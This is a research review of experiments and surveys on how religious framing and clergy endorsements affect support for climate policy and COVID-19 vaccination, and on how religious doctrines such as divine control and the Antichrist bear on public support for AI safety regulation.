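A religious tone alone does not seem to be enough to increase support for a policy. In *Religious Stewardship and Pro-Environmental Action*, Ng and Eom (2023) randomly assigned 604 American Christians to a video about caring for God's creation, a generic religious video or a control condition. The stewardship video increased guilt and anger about environmental problems, and people who felt more of these emotions were more likely to sign a petition for environmental policies. The generic religious video had no significant effect on policy support. Ng and Eom randomised the videos but not the emotions, so the evidence that guilt led people to sign is weaker than the evidence that the stewardship video increased guilt.

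Two experiments with broader audiences found that religious arguments had little or no effect. *Moral Frames and Climate Change Policy Attitudes* (Severson and Coleman, 2015) compared several arguments for climate policy, again on Mechanical Turk. Scientific, secular moral and economic fairness arguments raised support, but religious moral and economic efficiency arguments did not. Climate Access' *Moral messages transcend politics* adds that the moral arguments did not significantly narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives.

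McCright, Charters and colleagues (2016), in *Examining the Effectiveness of Climate Change Frames*, gave 1,591 Mechanical Turk workers one of ten invented news articles. All the articles mentioned a recent climate report and calls to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. Most also argued, in about 300 words, that reducing emissions would benefit the economy, national security or public health, or would be good stewardship of God's creation. Half the articles ended with a 142-word summary of climate change deniers' claims.

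The researchers tested whether each argument persuaded readers of its own point. Readers of the economic argument rated the economic effects of climate policy 1.16 points higher on a 7-point scale than readers of the basic article, and readers of the security argument rated the security effects 1.00 point higher. Readers of the stewardship argument rated the effects on God's creation only 0.12 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.19 to 0.43. Perhaps readers already believed that cutting pollution is good for creation. But unlike the economic argument, the stewardship argument also failed to raise support for cutting emissions.

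The stewardship argument had no effect among Christians either, although that comparison included only about 80 Christians per article. It did work when the denial text followed it, but only on people with no religion. This is probably an accident of the sample, as McCright and colleagues suspect.

The studies disagree partly because their audiences differed. Shin and Preston, Goldberg and colleagues, and Ng and Eom tested Christians, whereas only 46% of McCright and colleagues' participants were Christian. The choice of control group matters at least as much. Shin and Preston's control group read about baby names, so their result combines the effect of the religious argument with the effect of reading anything about protecting the earth. McCright and colleagues' control group read a call to reduce emissions, so their experiment measured only what the doctrine added.

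### Evangelical students and a climate scientist

Webb and Hayhoe (2017), in *Assessing the Influence of an Educational Presentation on Climate Change Beliefs*, studied an audience that campaigners find especially hard to reach. They surveyed 88 undergraduates at an evangelical college before and after a lecture by a Christian climate scientist. The website Skeptical Science identifies the college as Houghton College in New York and the lecturer as Katharine Hayhoe, and reports that 63% of the students were evangelicals and about half were conservatives. One group heard the lecture live, another watched a recording, and a third watched a recording without the section on common misconceptions. Belief in climate change rose by similar amounts in all three groups.

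Every student heard some version of the lecture, so the study had no control group. Students may have answered differently the second time because they had seen the questions before, or because they knew what the speaker hoped to hear. The lecture is still the most likely cause of an immediate rise. The design can't show whether the Christian framing contributed, because all three versions had it. With about 29 students per group, the lack of a difference between versions is only weak evidence that they have the same effect.

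Hayhoe et al. (2019) tested the framing directly in a follow-up, *Changing Evangelical Minds on Climate Change*, by showing a recorded lecture to students at evangelical institutions in New York, Texas and Canada. Belief rose on almost every question, as much among the most conservative group as among the others, and most of the gains were still significant a month later. Removing the Christian framing did not reduce the gains, except on a question about Christian responsibility. Hayhoe et al. suggest that the setting, an evangelical college with a faculty sponsor, may matter more than the religious content.

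This fits what McCright and colleagues found about the doctrine, and it leaves only a modest case for stewardship messages. They can influence Christians compared with no environmental message, but there is little evidence that they work better than a good secular message from someone the audience trusts.

### The divine control experiment

Kane and Perry instead studied a doctrine that might reduce support. They first analysed a national survey of 5,321 Americans by the Public Religion Research Institute. People who agreed more strongly that "God would not allow humans to destroy the Earth" were less likely to see climate change as a crisis, to think that people cause it, or to support policies against it. These associations remained after the researchers adjusted for other religious, political and demographic differences. Even an adjusted correlation can mislead, though, because someone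 who dislikes climate policy for political reasons may find the statement about God attractive as a result.

Their preregistered experiment addressed this problem by trying to change the belief. They randomly assigned 3,333 American adults to read one of two fictitious articles or to a control group with no article. The articles were almost identical, except that one reported a consensus among religious scholars that God, not humans, controls the earth's future, and the other reported a consensus that humans, not God, control it.

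People who read that God was in control were less likely than the other group to consider climate change a major problem or crisis, to think that policy must address it, and to request climate information from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, a US government science agency. The request is the most interesting result because it is an action rather than an opinion. Kane and Perry do not report an effect in the experiment on belief that humans cause climate change, although that belief was part of the pattern in the survey.

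Kane and Perry compared two articles that pushed concern in opposite directions, and they say the article about human control had the stronger influence. More than half of the difference must therefore come from that article raising concern, although their title attributes the result to telling people that God is in control. To use invented figures, if the article about human control raised concern by 4 points and the article about God lowered it by 2, the effect named in the title would account for a third of the 6-point difference. The useful finding for campaigners is that telling people humans control the future can raise concern.

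Both articles also cited religious scholars, so the experiment tests a doctrine and its messenger together. Kane and Perry expect such statements to have more influence when they come from a pastor.

Belief in divine control may also make people less likely to act on their other beliefs. *Religiosity Moderates the Link between Environmental Beliefs and Pro-Environmental Support* suggests that religious people act less on their environmental beliefs because they think an outside power is in charge. The idea also appears outside American politics. *Religious beliefs and climate change adaptation*, a study of three rural South African communities, describes a group of participants who thought that God controlled the climate and people could not influence it, but who were willing to change their beliefs.

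### Evidence from Muslim countries

Islam has its own doctrine of stewardship, in which each person is a *khalifah*, or God's steward on earth. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Rise of Ecotheology in Indonesia* reports that this doctrine is the more familiar idea in Indonesian public messages about the environment, and that the country's Ministry of Religious Affairs issued a sermon for Earth Day in April 2025.

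*Sink or Swim* (Sim, Gultom and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,827 adults in and around Jakarta, which is sinking because its residents and businesses pump out so much groundwater. One actor played both an imam and a scientist, changing only his clothes and greeting. In each role he recorded one video that ended with an Islamic argument for protecting nature and another that ended with academic research. All four videos began with the same two and a half minutes of facts. A control group watched a video about Jakarta's history.

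The table shows how many percentage points each video added to two beliefs.

| Messenger and final minute | Groundwater pumping drives the sinking | Jakarta will be completely submerged |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist, religious | +11.2 | +13.5 |
| Scientist, scientific | +11.6 | +12.2 |
| Imam, religious | +8.0 | about half the scientist's effect |
| Imam, scientific | +9.6 | about half the scientist's effect |

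The religious ending did about as well as the scientific one, and the messenger mattered more. Sim and colleagues had expected the imam to do best with a religious message and the scientist with a scientific one, but the scientist was more persuasive with both, though Muslim participants responded more strongly to the imam than other participants did. Support for policies barely changed. The largest gain, from the scientist with the religious ending, was 0.09 standard deviations and only marginally significant. Every video contained the facts, so the experiment didn't test a religious argument without them.

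A trial in Kuwait looks more favourable to religious messages, but its evidence is much weaker. In *Greening Systems by Greening Religion*, Shreedhar, Contu and colleagues (2024) told some participants that Islam makes people guardians of the earth who must not waste its resources. Participants then chose between the status quo and packages of water, energy and tree-planting policies. In the group that read the Islamic message, 64% never chose the status quo, compared with 47% of the control group.

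That comparison uses only 431 of the 1,073 participants, 369 who received the Islamic message and 62 who did not. Shreedhar and colleagues excluded the rest mainly because of a question meant to check whether people remembered the message. Many Muslims in the control group ticked the statement that Islam forbids waste, apparently because they thought it immoral not to, and were removed for answering incorrectly. The remaining control group was about 52% Muslim, compared with 74% of the group that received the message, which undoes much of the benefit of random assignment. The researchers also changed their main outcome after finding that people were not willing to pay for the policies.

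### What religious writers say about AI

Several of the doctrines that religious writers apply to AI have little to do with nature. The effects described below are predictions based partly on the climate experiments.

Human dignity is probably the religious teaching most widely used in arguments about AI. Genesis 1:27 says God created human beings in his own image, and many Jews and Christians conclude that every person has a worth that does not depend on intelligence or usefulness. The title of Pope Leo XIV's 2026 document on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("magnificent humanity"), reflects this theme. This doctrine should raise support for safety measures, especially those that keep people in charge of decisions about other people's lives. It may raise support less for emergency shutdown requirements, because a listener who thinks only humans bear God's image could decide that no machine will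 ever rival them and worry less about losing control of one.

Idolatry means worshipping something other than God, often something people have made. Isaiah 44 mocks a carpenter who burns half a log to bake his bread and bows down to the other half. *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican note from 2025, similarly warns against putting AI in God's place. Such warnings should make believers more wary of AI. But idolatry is the worshipper's own sin, so the obvious remedy is to change one's own habits. The warnings will probably have little effect on support for a law requiring AI testing unless preachers explain why a personal temptation calls for legislation.

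In the story of the Tower of Babel, in Genesis 11, people who share one language build a tower towards heaven to make a name for themselves. God confuses their language and scatters them. Read as a warning against building something out of pride, the story should raise support for limits on AI development. It is less suited to arguing for an international treaty, because God breaks up a united humanity. A listener could also take the story as a reason to leave AI to God, since he stops the builders himself.

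Belief in divine control should lower support for measures justified mainly by the risk that AI could end the human race. A Christian who believes that God would not let people destroy the earth has the same reason to doubt an AI catastrophe as a climate catastrophe. That Christian has no such reason to dismiss the risk of fraud, dangerous medical advice or a failed power grid, because God has allowed disasters of that size. A campaigner addressing such believers could talk about these smaller harms, or stress human responsibility, as Kane and Perry's more influential article did.

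The doctrine used most directly against AI safety measures concerns the Antichrist, a deceiver who, in Christian tradition, gains power before the end of the world. Peter Thiel, the billionaire co-founder of PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, has given several series of lectures on the subject. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) describes four talks in which he warned of government overreach and a one-world state. Lonsdale's *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* quotes his view that the Antichrist would take over the world by getting people to "talk about existential risk nonstop" and then offering regulation as the answer. According to Fortune (2026), Thiel's essay in the religious magazine *First Things* imagines an Antichrist who speaks of safety and ethics and builds harmonised regulation. Tuddenham's *Peter Thiel says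 Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (2026) reports that in Nashville in October 2026 Thiel called AI regulation a step towards a "one world government" and accused Barack Obama and Pope Leo of exploiting AI's unpopularity.

In Thiel's argument, AI may be dangerous, but the remedy is worse. People who accept this would take any warning of catastrophe as a reason to distrust whoever gives it, so more urgent warnings would not help. The argument should lower support most among Christians who already expect a world government in the last days, and it should reduce support for international agreements more than support for a state law on independent testing. The closest evidence is McCright and colleagues' climate denial text, which reduced support for cutting emissions. Their regression implies a drop of about 0.6 points on a 7-point scale among the most conservative participants, about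 0.2 for the average participant and roughly none among the most liberal. But that text repeated claims Americans had heard for years, and Thiel's argument is far less familiar.

Other Christians have disputed Thiel's reading. When he took the lectures to Rome in March 2026, Father Paolo Benanti, a former adviser on AI to Pope Francis, compared the plan to a "theological regime change", according to e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist*. Leonardo de Chirico, in Evangelicals Now's *The Antichrist?* (2026), describes Thiel as mixing ideas about the end of the world with a politics of rule by the rich. In *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, an analysis for Baptist News Global, Smiley (2026) argues that Thiel's own wealth, influence and surveillance technology make him a good candidate for the Antichrist. Many churchgoers who hear both sides may ask their own pastor whose interpretation to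 trust.

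## Shared faith and clergy endorsement in vaccine messages

A pastor can change a churchgoer's mind through authority or shared identity. With authority, she defers to him because his office or learning gives her reason to trust his judgement. With shared identity, she sees that someone like her holds the view and concludes that it suits people with her values. Most clergy can use both, since they hold an office in the church and share its members' faith. Some messengers have only one, such as a fellow parishioner, who has shared identity, or a doctor of unknown religion, who has authority.

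If an endorsement persuades through deference, its effect should depend on whether the endorser knows the subject, so a doctor's word on vaccines should count for more than a bishop's. If it persuades through shared identity, it should work only on members of the group, and best on those to whom the group means most. Researchers had reason to test both predictions during the COVID-19 pandemic, because many religious Americans were reluctant to get vaccinated and the US government was recruiting religious leaders to persuade them.

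### A scientist who shares the faith

Chu, Pink and Willer (2021), in *Religious identity cues increase vaccination intentions and trust in medical experts*, kept the authority constant and varied only the shared identity. In May and June 2021 they recruited 1,765 unvaccinated American Christians online, all at least moderately religious. Everyone read a biography of Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (the US government's medical research agency), watched him answer questions about the vaccines' safety and effectiveness, and read a short essay about medical experts' support for vaccination.

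One randomly chosen group saw the same material with religious additions. The biography identified Collins as a Christian, the essay gave statistics on how many medical experts are people of faith, and Collins began the video by declaring his "trust in Jesus as the source of all truth". The table shows the effects of these additions on 100-point scales.

| Outcome | Effect of the religious additions | 95% confidence interval |
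|---|---|---|
| Intention to get vaccinated | +1.45 | 0.16 to 2.73 |
| Willingness to encourage others | +1.69 | 0.27 to 3.11 |
| Trust in Collins | +8.42 | 6.11 to 10.72 |
| Belief that Collins shares one's values | +14.2 | 12.1 to 16.3 |

When Christians learned that Collins, a scientist, shared their faith, their trust in him rose nearly six times as much as their intention to get vaccinated. The effects were larger among more religious participants, as the shared identity route predicts, although the evidence for this difference is borderline for vaccination intentions (p = 0.05).

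The control group also heard Collins recommend the vaccine, so the 1.45-point difference measures only the effect of adding shared faith to a medical endorsement. The whole message, including the endorsement, may have had a larger effect. Chu and colleagues did not weight their online sample to represent unvaccinated Christians, and they measured intentions rather than vaccinations.

The researchers attribute the gains to participants' belief that Collins shared their values. But in their statistical analysis, this belief accounts for a 3.37-point rise in vaccination intentions, more than twice the total effect. If that estimate is right, the religious additions must also have lowered intentions by about 1.9 points in some other way. Perhaps some participants thought less of a scientist who mentioned Jesus in a medical interview. It is at least as likely that the analysis overstates the role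 of shared values, because people who are becoming more favorable to a vaccine may well rate its advocate as closer to their own values.

### A bishop, a doctor and a senator

Chu and colleagues used a scientist as the messenger partly because clergy usually lack expertise on how a disease spreads or how safe a vaccine is. Viskupič and Wiltse tested a clergy member in *The Messenger Matters*. In April 2021 they surveyed 709 unvaccinated registered voters in South Dakota. The control group read about a local ice hockey team. Three other groups read the same recommendation to get vaccinated, attributed to a Lutheran bishop, the president of the state medical association, or John Thune, a Republican senator from the state. The text contained no scripture or doctrine, so the experiment tested the effect of the messenger without a religious frame.

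The supplement to *The Messenger Matters* gives the average interest in vaccination for the 596 people in the main analysis, on a scale from 1 ("not at all interested") to 5 ("very interested").

| Participants | Number | Control | Bishop | Doctor | Senator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 596 | 1.86 | 2.32 | 1.97 | 1.77 |
| Evangelicals | 230 | 1.39 | 2.08 | 1.81 | 1.79 |
| Republicans | 346 | 1.66 | 1.81 | 1.83 | 1.64 |
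| Independents | 210 | 1.99 | 1.82 | 1.91 | 2.08 |
| Democrats | 35 | 2.73 | 4.27 | 3.95 | 1.76 |

Among all participants, only the bishop raised interest significantly, by 0.46 points, and that result barely meets the usual threshold for significance. Her 0.35-point lead over the doctor could easily be due to chance, since the published confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 0.23 for the difference. She did clearly better than the senator.

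Evangelicals responded strongly to the bishop and also significantly to the doctor. The bishop made little difference to Republicans or independents, however, so most of the overall gain seems to come from Democrats, whose average rose by more than a point and a half. Only 35 Democrats took part, about nine per message, and the researchers' weighting increased their influence on the overall average. If a few of them had answered differently, the overall result could have disappeared.

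It is also unclear why the bishop succeeded. She had no medical authority, and most evangelicals in the study would not have belonged to her denomination, the Evangelical Lutheran Church in America, which is mainline Protestant rather than evangelical despite its name. Participants gave the church an average warmth rating of 41 out of 100, compared with 47 for Thune and 56 for the medical association. Some evangelicals may have taken the church's name as a sign of shared identity, or trusted any member of the clergy more than a politician.

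### Does faith add anything to a party or professional cue?

Vaccine messages could also appeal to shared party instead of shared faith. *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* cites an estimate that Republicans made up 60% of unvaccinated American adults in late October 2021. In *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans*, Pink, Chu and colleagues (2021) showed unvaccinated Republicans a vaccine endorsement from either Republican or Democratic leaders, or neutral material. Vaccination intentions were 5.7% higher after the Republican endorsement than after the neutral material, and 7.0% higher than after the Democratic endorsement.

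These gains look much larger than the 1.45 points that shared faith produced, but the comparison puts faith at a disadvantage because Pink and colleagues compared an endorsement with no endorsement, whereas Chu and colleagues compared two endorsements, both from Collins. A fairer test would have Collins mention his church to one group and his party to another. Chu and colleagues recommend comparing religion with other identities, such as race.

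Belonging to the same party as the audience also doesn't guarantee influence. Thune's message made almost no difference among South Dakota's Republicans (1.64, compared with 1.66 in the control group). Donald Trump had more success with his own voters. Robertson, Bentele and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters*, assigned 387 unvaccinated Trump voters to a video of Trump endorsing the vaccine, a video of an expert giving facts, or a control group. Those who saw Trump were 85% more likely than the control group to answer "yes" rather than "no" when asked if they intended to get vaccinated. Each group had only about 130 people, so the true figure could be much smaller.

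Among the general public, by contrast, Trump's endorsement reduced support for vaccination. In October 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine was available, *Endorsements vs. information* found that it lowered Americans' vaccination intentions by 9 points on average and widened the gap between the parties. An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, raised intentions by 5.5 points, with no significant difference between the parties. When people saw both endorsements, Fauci's cancelled out the drop caused by Trump's.

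Fauci's result fits the authority route, since people of both parties deferred to a doctor on a medical question. But by 2021, many of those still unvaccinated had already ignored months of advice from doctors, so shared identity could matter more for them. The best evidence that it does is the small gain Chu and colleagues found. Faith might also have an advantage over party because Christians belong to both parties, so a Christian scientist need not alienate either side. But Chu and colleagues recruited only Christians, so their experiment can't show how anyone else would react to a scientist who talks about Jesus.

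### What people say would persuade them

Surveys seem to give faith-based outreach much stronger support. In March 2021 the Public Religion Research Institute (PRRI) and an interfaith organisation, IFYC, asked Americans about six approaches: a religious leader encouraging vaccination or getting vaccinated, a fellow member of the congregation getting vaccinated, and a religious community holding an information forum, hosting a vaccination site or helping people book appointments. *Religious Identities and the Race Against the Virus* (PRRI, 2021) reports that 26% of vaccine-hesitant people said at least one of these would make them more likely to get vaccinated. Among those who attended religious services at least a few times a year, 44% said so.

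These figures do not measure how many people an endorsement would persuade. The total includes anyone who picked even one of six approaches, two of which are practical help. Someone who would get vaccinated if the nearest church ran a clinic may just lack transport. The question also asks people to predict their reaction to something that has not happened, and they may have little idea. This can lead to the error that Graham and Coppock described, since a hesitant churchgoer may say that her pastor's advice would matter when she only means that she likes him.

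Even an accurate answer may describe a very small change. If the 1.45-point gain in Chu and colleagues' experiment came entirely from 44% of the participants, they would have moved by an average of only 3.3 points out of 100. All of them could truthfully say that the message made them more likely to get vaccinated, but very few would have gone from refusing to accepting.

Some other influences in the survey were more popular than faith. Among hesitant people, 40% said that seeing a close friend or relative get vaccinated would make them more likely to do so, and 40% said the same of a doctor or other health care provider. These questions have the same weakness, but they make the survey a weaker argument for clergy in particular. PRRI (2021) went further in its June follow-up than in the first report, stating that faith-based approaches "can—and did" influence hesitant groups to get vaccinated.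 A survey without a randomised comparison can't establish this, because people who credit their pastor might have got vaccinated anyway.

VCU News' *Evangelicals were less likely to get COVID-19 vaccine* (2022) describes the opposite finding. In research led by Guidry, evangelicals who had talked with faith leaders were less likely to get vaccinated. This finding has the same problem, since the faith leaders may have discouraged them, or people who already had doubts may have been more likely to seek out a pastor.

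Interviews are more useful for learning how a religious messenger can fail or backfire. In *Factors Influencing COVID-19 Vaccine Uptake among Spanish-Speaking Pregnant People*, some religious participants said that a pastor in an advertisement made no difference because they kept their faith and their views on vaccines separate. Others took away the opposite of the intended message. One said the ad would make her think "I'm going to put it in God's hands". The pastor's presence seems to have brought to mind the reassuring belief that God is in control, although he did not mention it.

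### Field studies outside the United States

The literature on faith-based vaccine campaigns is large and mostly favourable. Song, Blake-Hepburn and colleagues (2024) reviewed 167 initiatives around the world in *Public health partnerships with faith-based organizations to support vaccination uptake*, and 71.3% reported success. Most of these success reports rest on interviews, media coverage, webinars and the organisers' own accounts. Only 37 initiatives (22.2%) reported positive quantitative results, and five of those results come from randomised trials. Song and colleagues warn of publication bias and note that organisations seeking further funding have a reason to report success.

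Even the five randomised trials are less favourable than the count suggests. One, Chu and colleagues' survey experiment, did not measure vaccination. Another, in Cross River State, Nigeria, measured whether children were vaccinated but found no effect on its main outcome.

*Effects of engaging communities in decision-making and action* (Oyo-Ita, Bosch-Capblanch and colleagues, 2021) describes the Nigerian trial, in which researchers randomly assigned eight local government areas to the programme or to a control group. They trained 23 leaders in each of the four programme areas over 18 months. Most were village heads, and about a quarter were religious leaders, nearly all of them Christian. The leaders then promoted vaccination at community meetings, in churches and in a mosque. Surveys before and after the programme each covered about 2,600 children under two. The table shows the results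 for three outcomes.

| Children | Programme areas, before | Programme areas, after | Control areas, before | Control areas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to date with all vaccines | 46% | 52% | 48% | 55% |
| With no vaccines at all | 7% | 0.4% | 10% | 10% |
| With measles vaccine on time | 19% | 41% | 24% | 24% |

The programme did not change the share of children who were up to date with their vaccines, the researchers' chosen main outcome. But almost no children in the programme areas remained completely unvaccinated, and many more got their measles vaccine on time. Oyo-Ita and colleagues suggest that the health system limited the main outcome, since most clinics offered vaccination only once a month.

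The religious leaders' contribution can't be separated from the rest of the programme, which also trained health workers and revived local health committees that had stopped meeting. Interviewers saw more vaccination cards in the programme areas as the trial went on, which could have biased the comparison. Eight areas are also few for a randomised trial. The large fall in unvaccinated children is still hard to dismiss, because nothing similar happened in the control areas.

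Two randomised trials in Pakistan isolate the role of religious leaders more clearly, although neither is about vaccination. Vyborny (2024), in *Religious Leaders' Compliance with State Authority*, tested whether one-to-one conversations persuaded religious leaders to follow a government mask rule. Leaders who had them were 25% more likely to tell worshippers to wear a mask at prayers. Adding religious content to the conversation made no difference. The effect came mainly from leaders who already understood how COVID-19 spreads, so the conversations probably worked more by prompting them to act than by teaching them. The trial shows that outsiders can recruit religious leaders as messengers, which is only the first step towards changing what congregations do.

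In *The Power of Faith*, Avdeenko, Gärtner and colleagues (2025) compared a remote COVID-19 awareness campaign in rural Pakistan with the same campaign plus endorsements that imams broadcast over loudspeakers. People worked less and had less social contact, as the campaign recommended, but the reductions were significant only where imams took part, and largest among men. That contrast alone is weak evidence that the imams made the difference, but Avdeenko and colleagues also concluded that their results could not be explained by how, or how often, people received the campaign. Working less was also costly, since a day without work usually means a day without pay.

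A better test of religious leaders' effect on vaccination is planned in Aceh, a strongly Muslim province of Indonesia. Ladhania, Ichsan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving uptake of pediatric vaccines through religious conferences and mobile vaccine clinics*, describe a trial that will introduce religious conferences and mobile clinics to different communities in random order. Because the programme combines the two, a rise in vaccination could come from the clinics alone. Most of the leaders interviewed for *Religious leaders' perspectives on childhood immunization in Bauchi State, Nigeria* endorsed immunisation and described promoting it in sermons. The study did not measure what their congregations did, and the paper warns against inferring any effect on vaccination.

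### When endorsement helped

Endorsements have worked best where the audience trusted the endorser, and that trust varies greatly between countries. In a Chilean survey, *Factors Influencing the Acceptance of COVID-19 Vaccines*, 64% of people said they did not trust religious leaders, a larger share than distrusted politicians. Those who did trust religious leaders were less willing to accept yearly vaccination or to vaccinate children. A health ministry that recruited bishops there would put off some people and would have to persuade many others.

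Clergy can also use their influence against vaccines. For *The role of religious leaders in promoting acceptance of vaccination*, Ruijs, Hautvast and colleagues (2013) interviewed leaders of an orthodox Protestant community in the Netherlands where few people vaccinate, asking about their part in both refusal and acceptance. Song and colleagues report that influential clergy in some Orthodox parishes in Romania openly opposed COVID-19 vaccines even as the church carried out pandemic relief work. Clergy influence can also fade, as the PRRI surveys cited in the Berkley Center's *COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy* suggest. Hesitant members of most religious groups were less likely to turn to faith leaders for information in June 2021 than in March.

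Asking for something specific that people could do straight away also helped. The imams in Pakistan asked worshippers to wear a mask or stay at home. In Nigeria, the clearest gains were in children getting a first vaccine and getting the measles vaccine on time, while completing the whole schedule took repeated visits to clinics that were often closed. A vague request to trust medical experts would be harder to act on, and Chu and colleagues' experiment suggests that a large gain in trust may bring only a small gain in the intention to act.

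Finally, endorsements need an undecided audience. In PRRI's March 2021 survey, 26% of hesitant people said a faith-based approach would make them more likely to get vaccinated, compared with 6% to 8% of those who had ruled it out. *Despite misinformation, low trust, and conflict in Somalia, high demand for vaccines* found that none of the endorsements in its first survey changed acceptance, possibly because few people were hesitant to begin with. Between March and November 2021, the share of Americans who were hesitant about the vaccine fell from 28% to 9%, while the share who refused it barely moved, from 14% to 13%. In November, PRRI found some of the highest rates of refusal among white evangelicals who regularly attended church, the people with the most opportunities to hear from a pastor.

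## When a pope takes a position: climate in 2015 and AI in 2026

A parish priest who recommends a vaccine speaks mostly to people who came to hear him. By contrast, most people learn about a papal encyclical, a formal letter of teaching to the Church, from the news, often along with the reactions of politicians and commentators. Both Catholics and non-Catholics hear about it, and they judge the pope as well as his argument.

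Pope Francis released *Laudato Si'*, his encyclical on the environment, on 18 June 2015. Pope Leo XIV presented *Magnifica Humanitas*, on AI, on 25 May 2026. Several research teams surveyed Americans around the release of *Laudato Si'*, and their surveys are the most direct evidence of what happens when a pope enters a public dispute.

### What Francis asked for and who heard him

Schonfeld and Winter-Levy (2020), in *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States*, distinguish Francis's factual argument in *Laudato Si'*, that scientists agree the climate is warming, from his argument that Christians have a moral and religious duty to protect the environment. Francis also called for policies that would drastically reduce carbon dioxide emissions within a few years, so support for climate policy is a fair test of whether he persuaded people.

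American Catholics were already divided by party over climate change. Pew Research Center's *Catholics Divided Over Global Warming* (2015), published two days before the encyclical, reported that Catholics' views were much like the general public's. Among Catholic Democrats, 62% believed human activity was warming the earth, compared with 24% of Catholic Republicans.

Some Republican politicians had also given their voters a reason to ignore the pope. Jeb Bush, a Catholic running for president, said he didn't get his economic policy from the pope. Rick Santorum, a Catholic former senator, said it was probably better to leave science to the scientists. Both men denied that the pope's religious authority extended to climate change, though neither questioned the authority itself.

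Most Americans did not hear about the encyclical. The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research and researchers at Yale polled Americans a month after its release. *New survey on Americans' views on papal encyclical on climate change* (2015) reports that fewer than one in three Americans, and 40% of Catholics, knew about Francis's efforts to make global warming a priority for the Church. Only 23% of the Catholics who knew had heard about it at Mass, which is about 9% of all Catholics. Awareness does not seem to have grown much since. The Catholic Herald (2026) describes a later survey by CARA, a Catholic research centre, in which 33% of American Catholics had heard of *Laudato Si'*.

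Low awareness limits how far an encyclical can move national opinion. If it raised support for a policy by 5 points among people who had heard of it, and 30% of the public had heard of it, overall support would rise by only 1.5 points, which is too small a change for most polls to detect.

### The "Francis effect"

The best-known evidence that Pope Francis influenced public opinion on climate change comes from Edward Maibach and colleagues, who surveyed the same 905 Americans in spring 2015 and again that October, several weeks after his US visit. They concluded that Americans, especially Catholics, had become more engaged and concerned, partly because of the pope. *The Francis Effect* (2015), from the George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication, summarises their report. Commonweal, a Catholic magazine, gives figures for the 222 Catholics in the sample.

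| View of global warming among Catholics | Spring 2015 | October 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain that it is happening | 31% | 44% |
| A major moral issue | 18% | 23% |
| A lifestyle issue | 35% | 44% |
| A result of human activity | 57% | 56% |

Certainty rose by 13 points among Catholics and by 6 points among Americans as a whole. Most other climate news reached everyone, so the larger rise among Catholics is some evidence that the pope made a difference. The 5-point rise in moral concern is less reliable, because chance could account for much of it in a sample of 222 people. Francis had also stressed that human activity causes global warming, but Catholics' views on that did not change.

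Policy support also did not rise along with concern. Climate Access' *The Francis Effect* reports that support for strict carbon dioxide limits on coal-fired power plants fell by 3 points among Americans. The drop may have been unrelated to the pope, since President Obama announced new limits on power plants that August, which may have made the question more partisan.

Maibach and colleagues also asked people whether the pope had influenced their views. Among Catholics, 35% said he had, though most of these said only "a little". Among all Americans, the figure was 17%. Half of that 17% said they had become more concerned and 8% said less concerned, or about 8.5% and 1.4% of the public. Yet only one American in twenty said their opinion on global warming had changed over the past year. Some of the people who credited the pope were probably reporting that they agreed with him rather than that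 he had influenced them, an error that Graham and Coppock found in answers to questions of this kind.

The same doubt applies to another national survey, which National Catholic Reporter describes. In it, 15% of Americans said the encyclical had made them more convinced that global warming is happening and requires action, and 3% said it had made them less convinced. Catholics gave nearly identical answers, which is surprising if the answers reflected the pope's influence, since he leads their church.

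### Catholics who attend Mass every week

A before-and-after survey cannot separate the pope's influence from everything else that happened in 2015. Schonfeld and Winter-Levy tried to do so with what appears to be the same panel of people. They compared Catholics who went to church at least once a week with everyone else:

effect = (change among weekly attenders) − (change among everyone else)

The subtraction removes the effect of any event that influenced both groups equally. The result is the pope's effect only if nothing else in those months affected devout Catholics differently from other people. It may also understate that effect, because the comparison group also heard about the encyclical and became more favourable to climate action.

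Weekly attenders became more likely than others to say that Congress, the president, companies and citizens should do more about global warming, and this difference was statistically significant. They also moved further towards seeing global warming as a religious issue, and those who had doubted global warming became more certain that it was happening, but both results fell just short of significance (p = 0.067 and p = 0.079). The result for doubters rests on very few people, since weekly attenders who doubted global warming are a small part of any national sample.

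Schonfeld and Winter-Levy also found that people who grew more certain that global warming was happening tended to want more action. Coming to see it as a religious issue did not predict wanting more action in the same way. On this evidence, Francis gained support for climate action mainly by convincing people that warming was happening.

That would weaken the case for moral framing, but the evidence is only suggestive. No study randomly assigned people to a treatment that changed one belief but not the other. Also, the survey question asked whether global warming was a "religious issue", and a Catholic could come to feel a strong moral duty to act without calling the issue religious.

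The clearest gains in activity came from people who already agreed with Francis. Myers, Roser‐Renouf and colleagues (2017), in *Exposure to the Pope's Climate Change Message Activated Convinced Americans*, used a panel from the same months to study whether people acted on their concern. Among people who had heard little of the pope's message, the odds of having rewarded a company for its climate record were about 1.6 times higher for each one-point rise in concern. Among people who had heard a lot, they were about 2.6 times higher for each point. Willingness to join a campaign followed the same pattern. There was no significant difference for contacting a government official, which takes more effort.

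Exposure was not random here either. People who follow climate news closely could have heard more from the pope and done more for the cause without one causing the other. Myers and colleagues reduced this problem by accounting for what each person was already doing in the spring. If the effect is real, an encyclical can help a cause without changing anyone's mind, because legislators notice active supporters more than silent ones.

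### Division among people who had heard of the encyclical

Li and colleagues (2016) reached a less hopeful conclusion from a different survey. Interviewers for the Annenberg Public Policy Center telephoned 1,381 people a week before the encyclical's release and another 1,374 two weeks after. Li and colleagues compared people who had heard of the encyclical with people who had not.

Researchers found that the 2015 encyclical had no broad effect on concern about climate change. But liberals who had heard of it were more concerned than liberals who had not, while conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned than other conservatives. The same pattern appeared for the belief that climate change would hurt the poor most. The pattern did not differ between Catholics and non-Catholics. The associations were small, with standardised coefficients of about 0.1.

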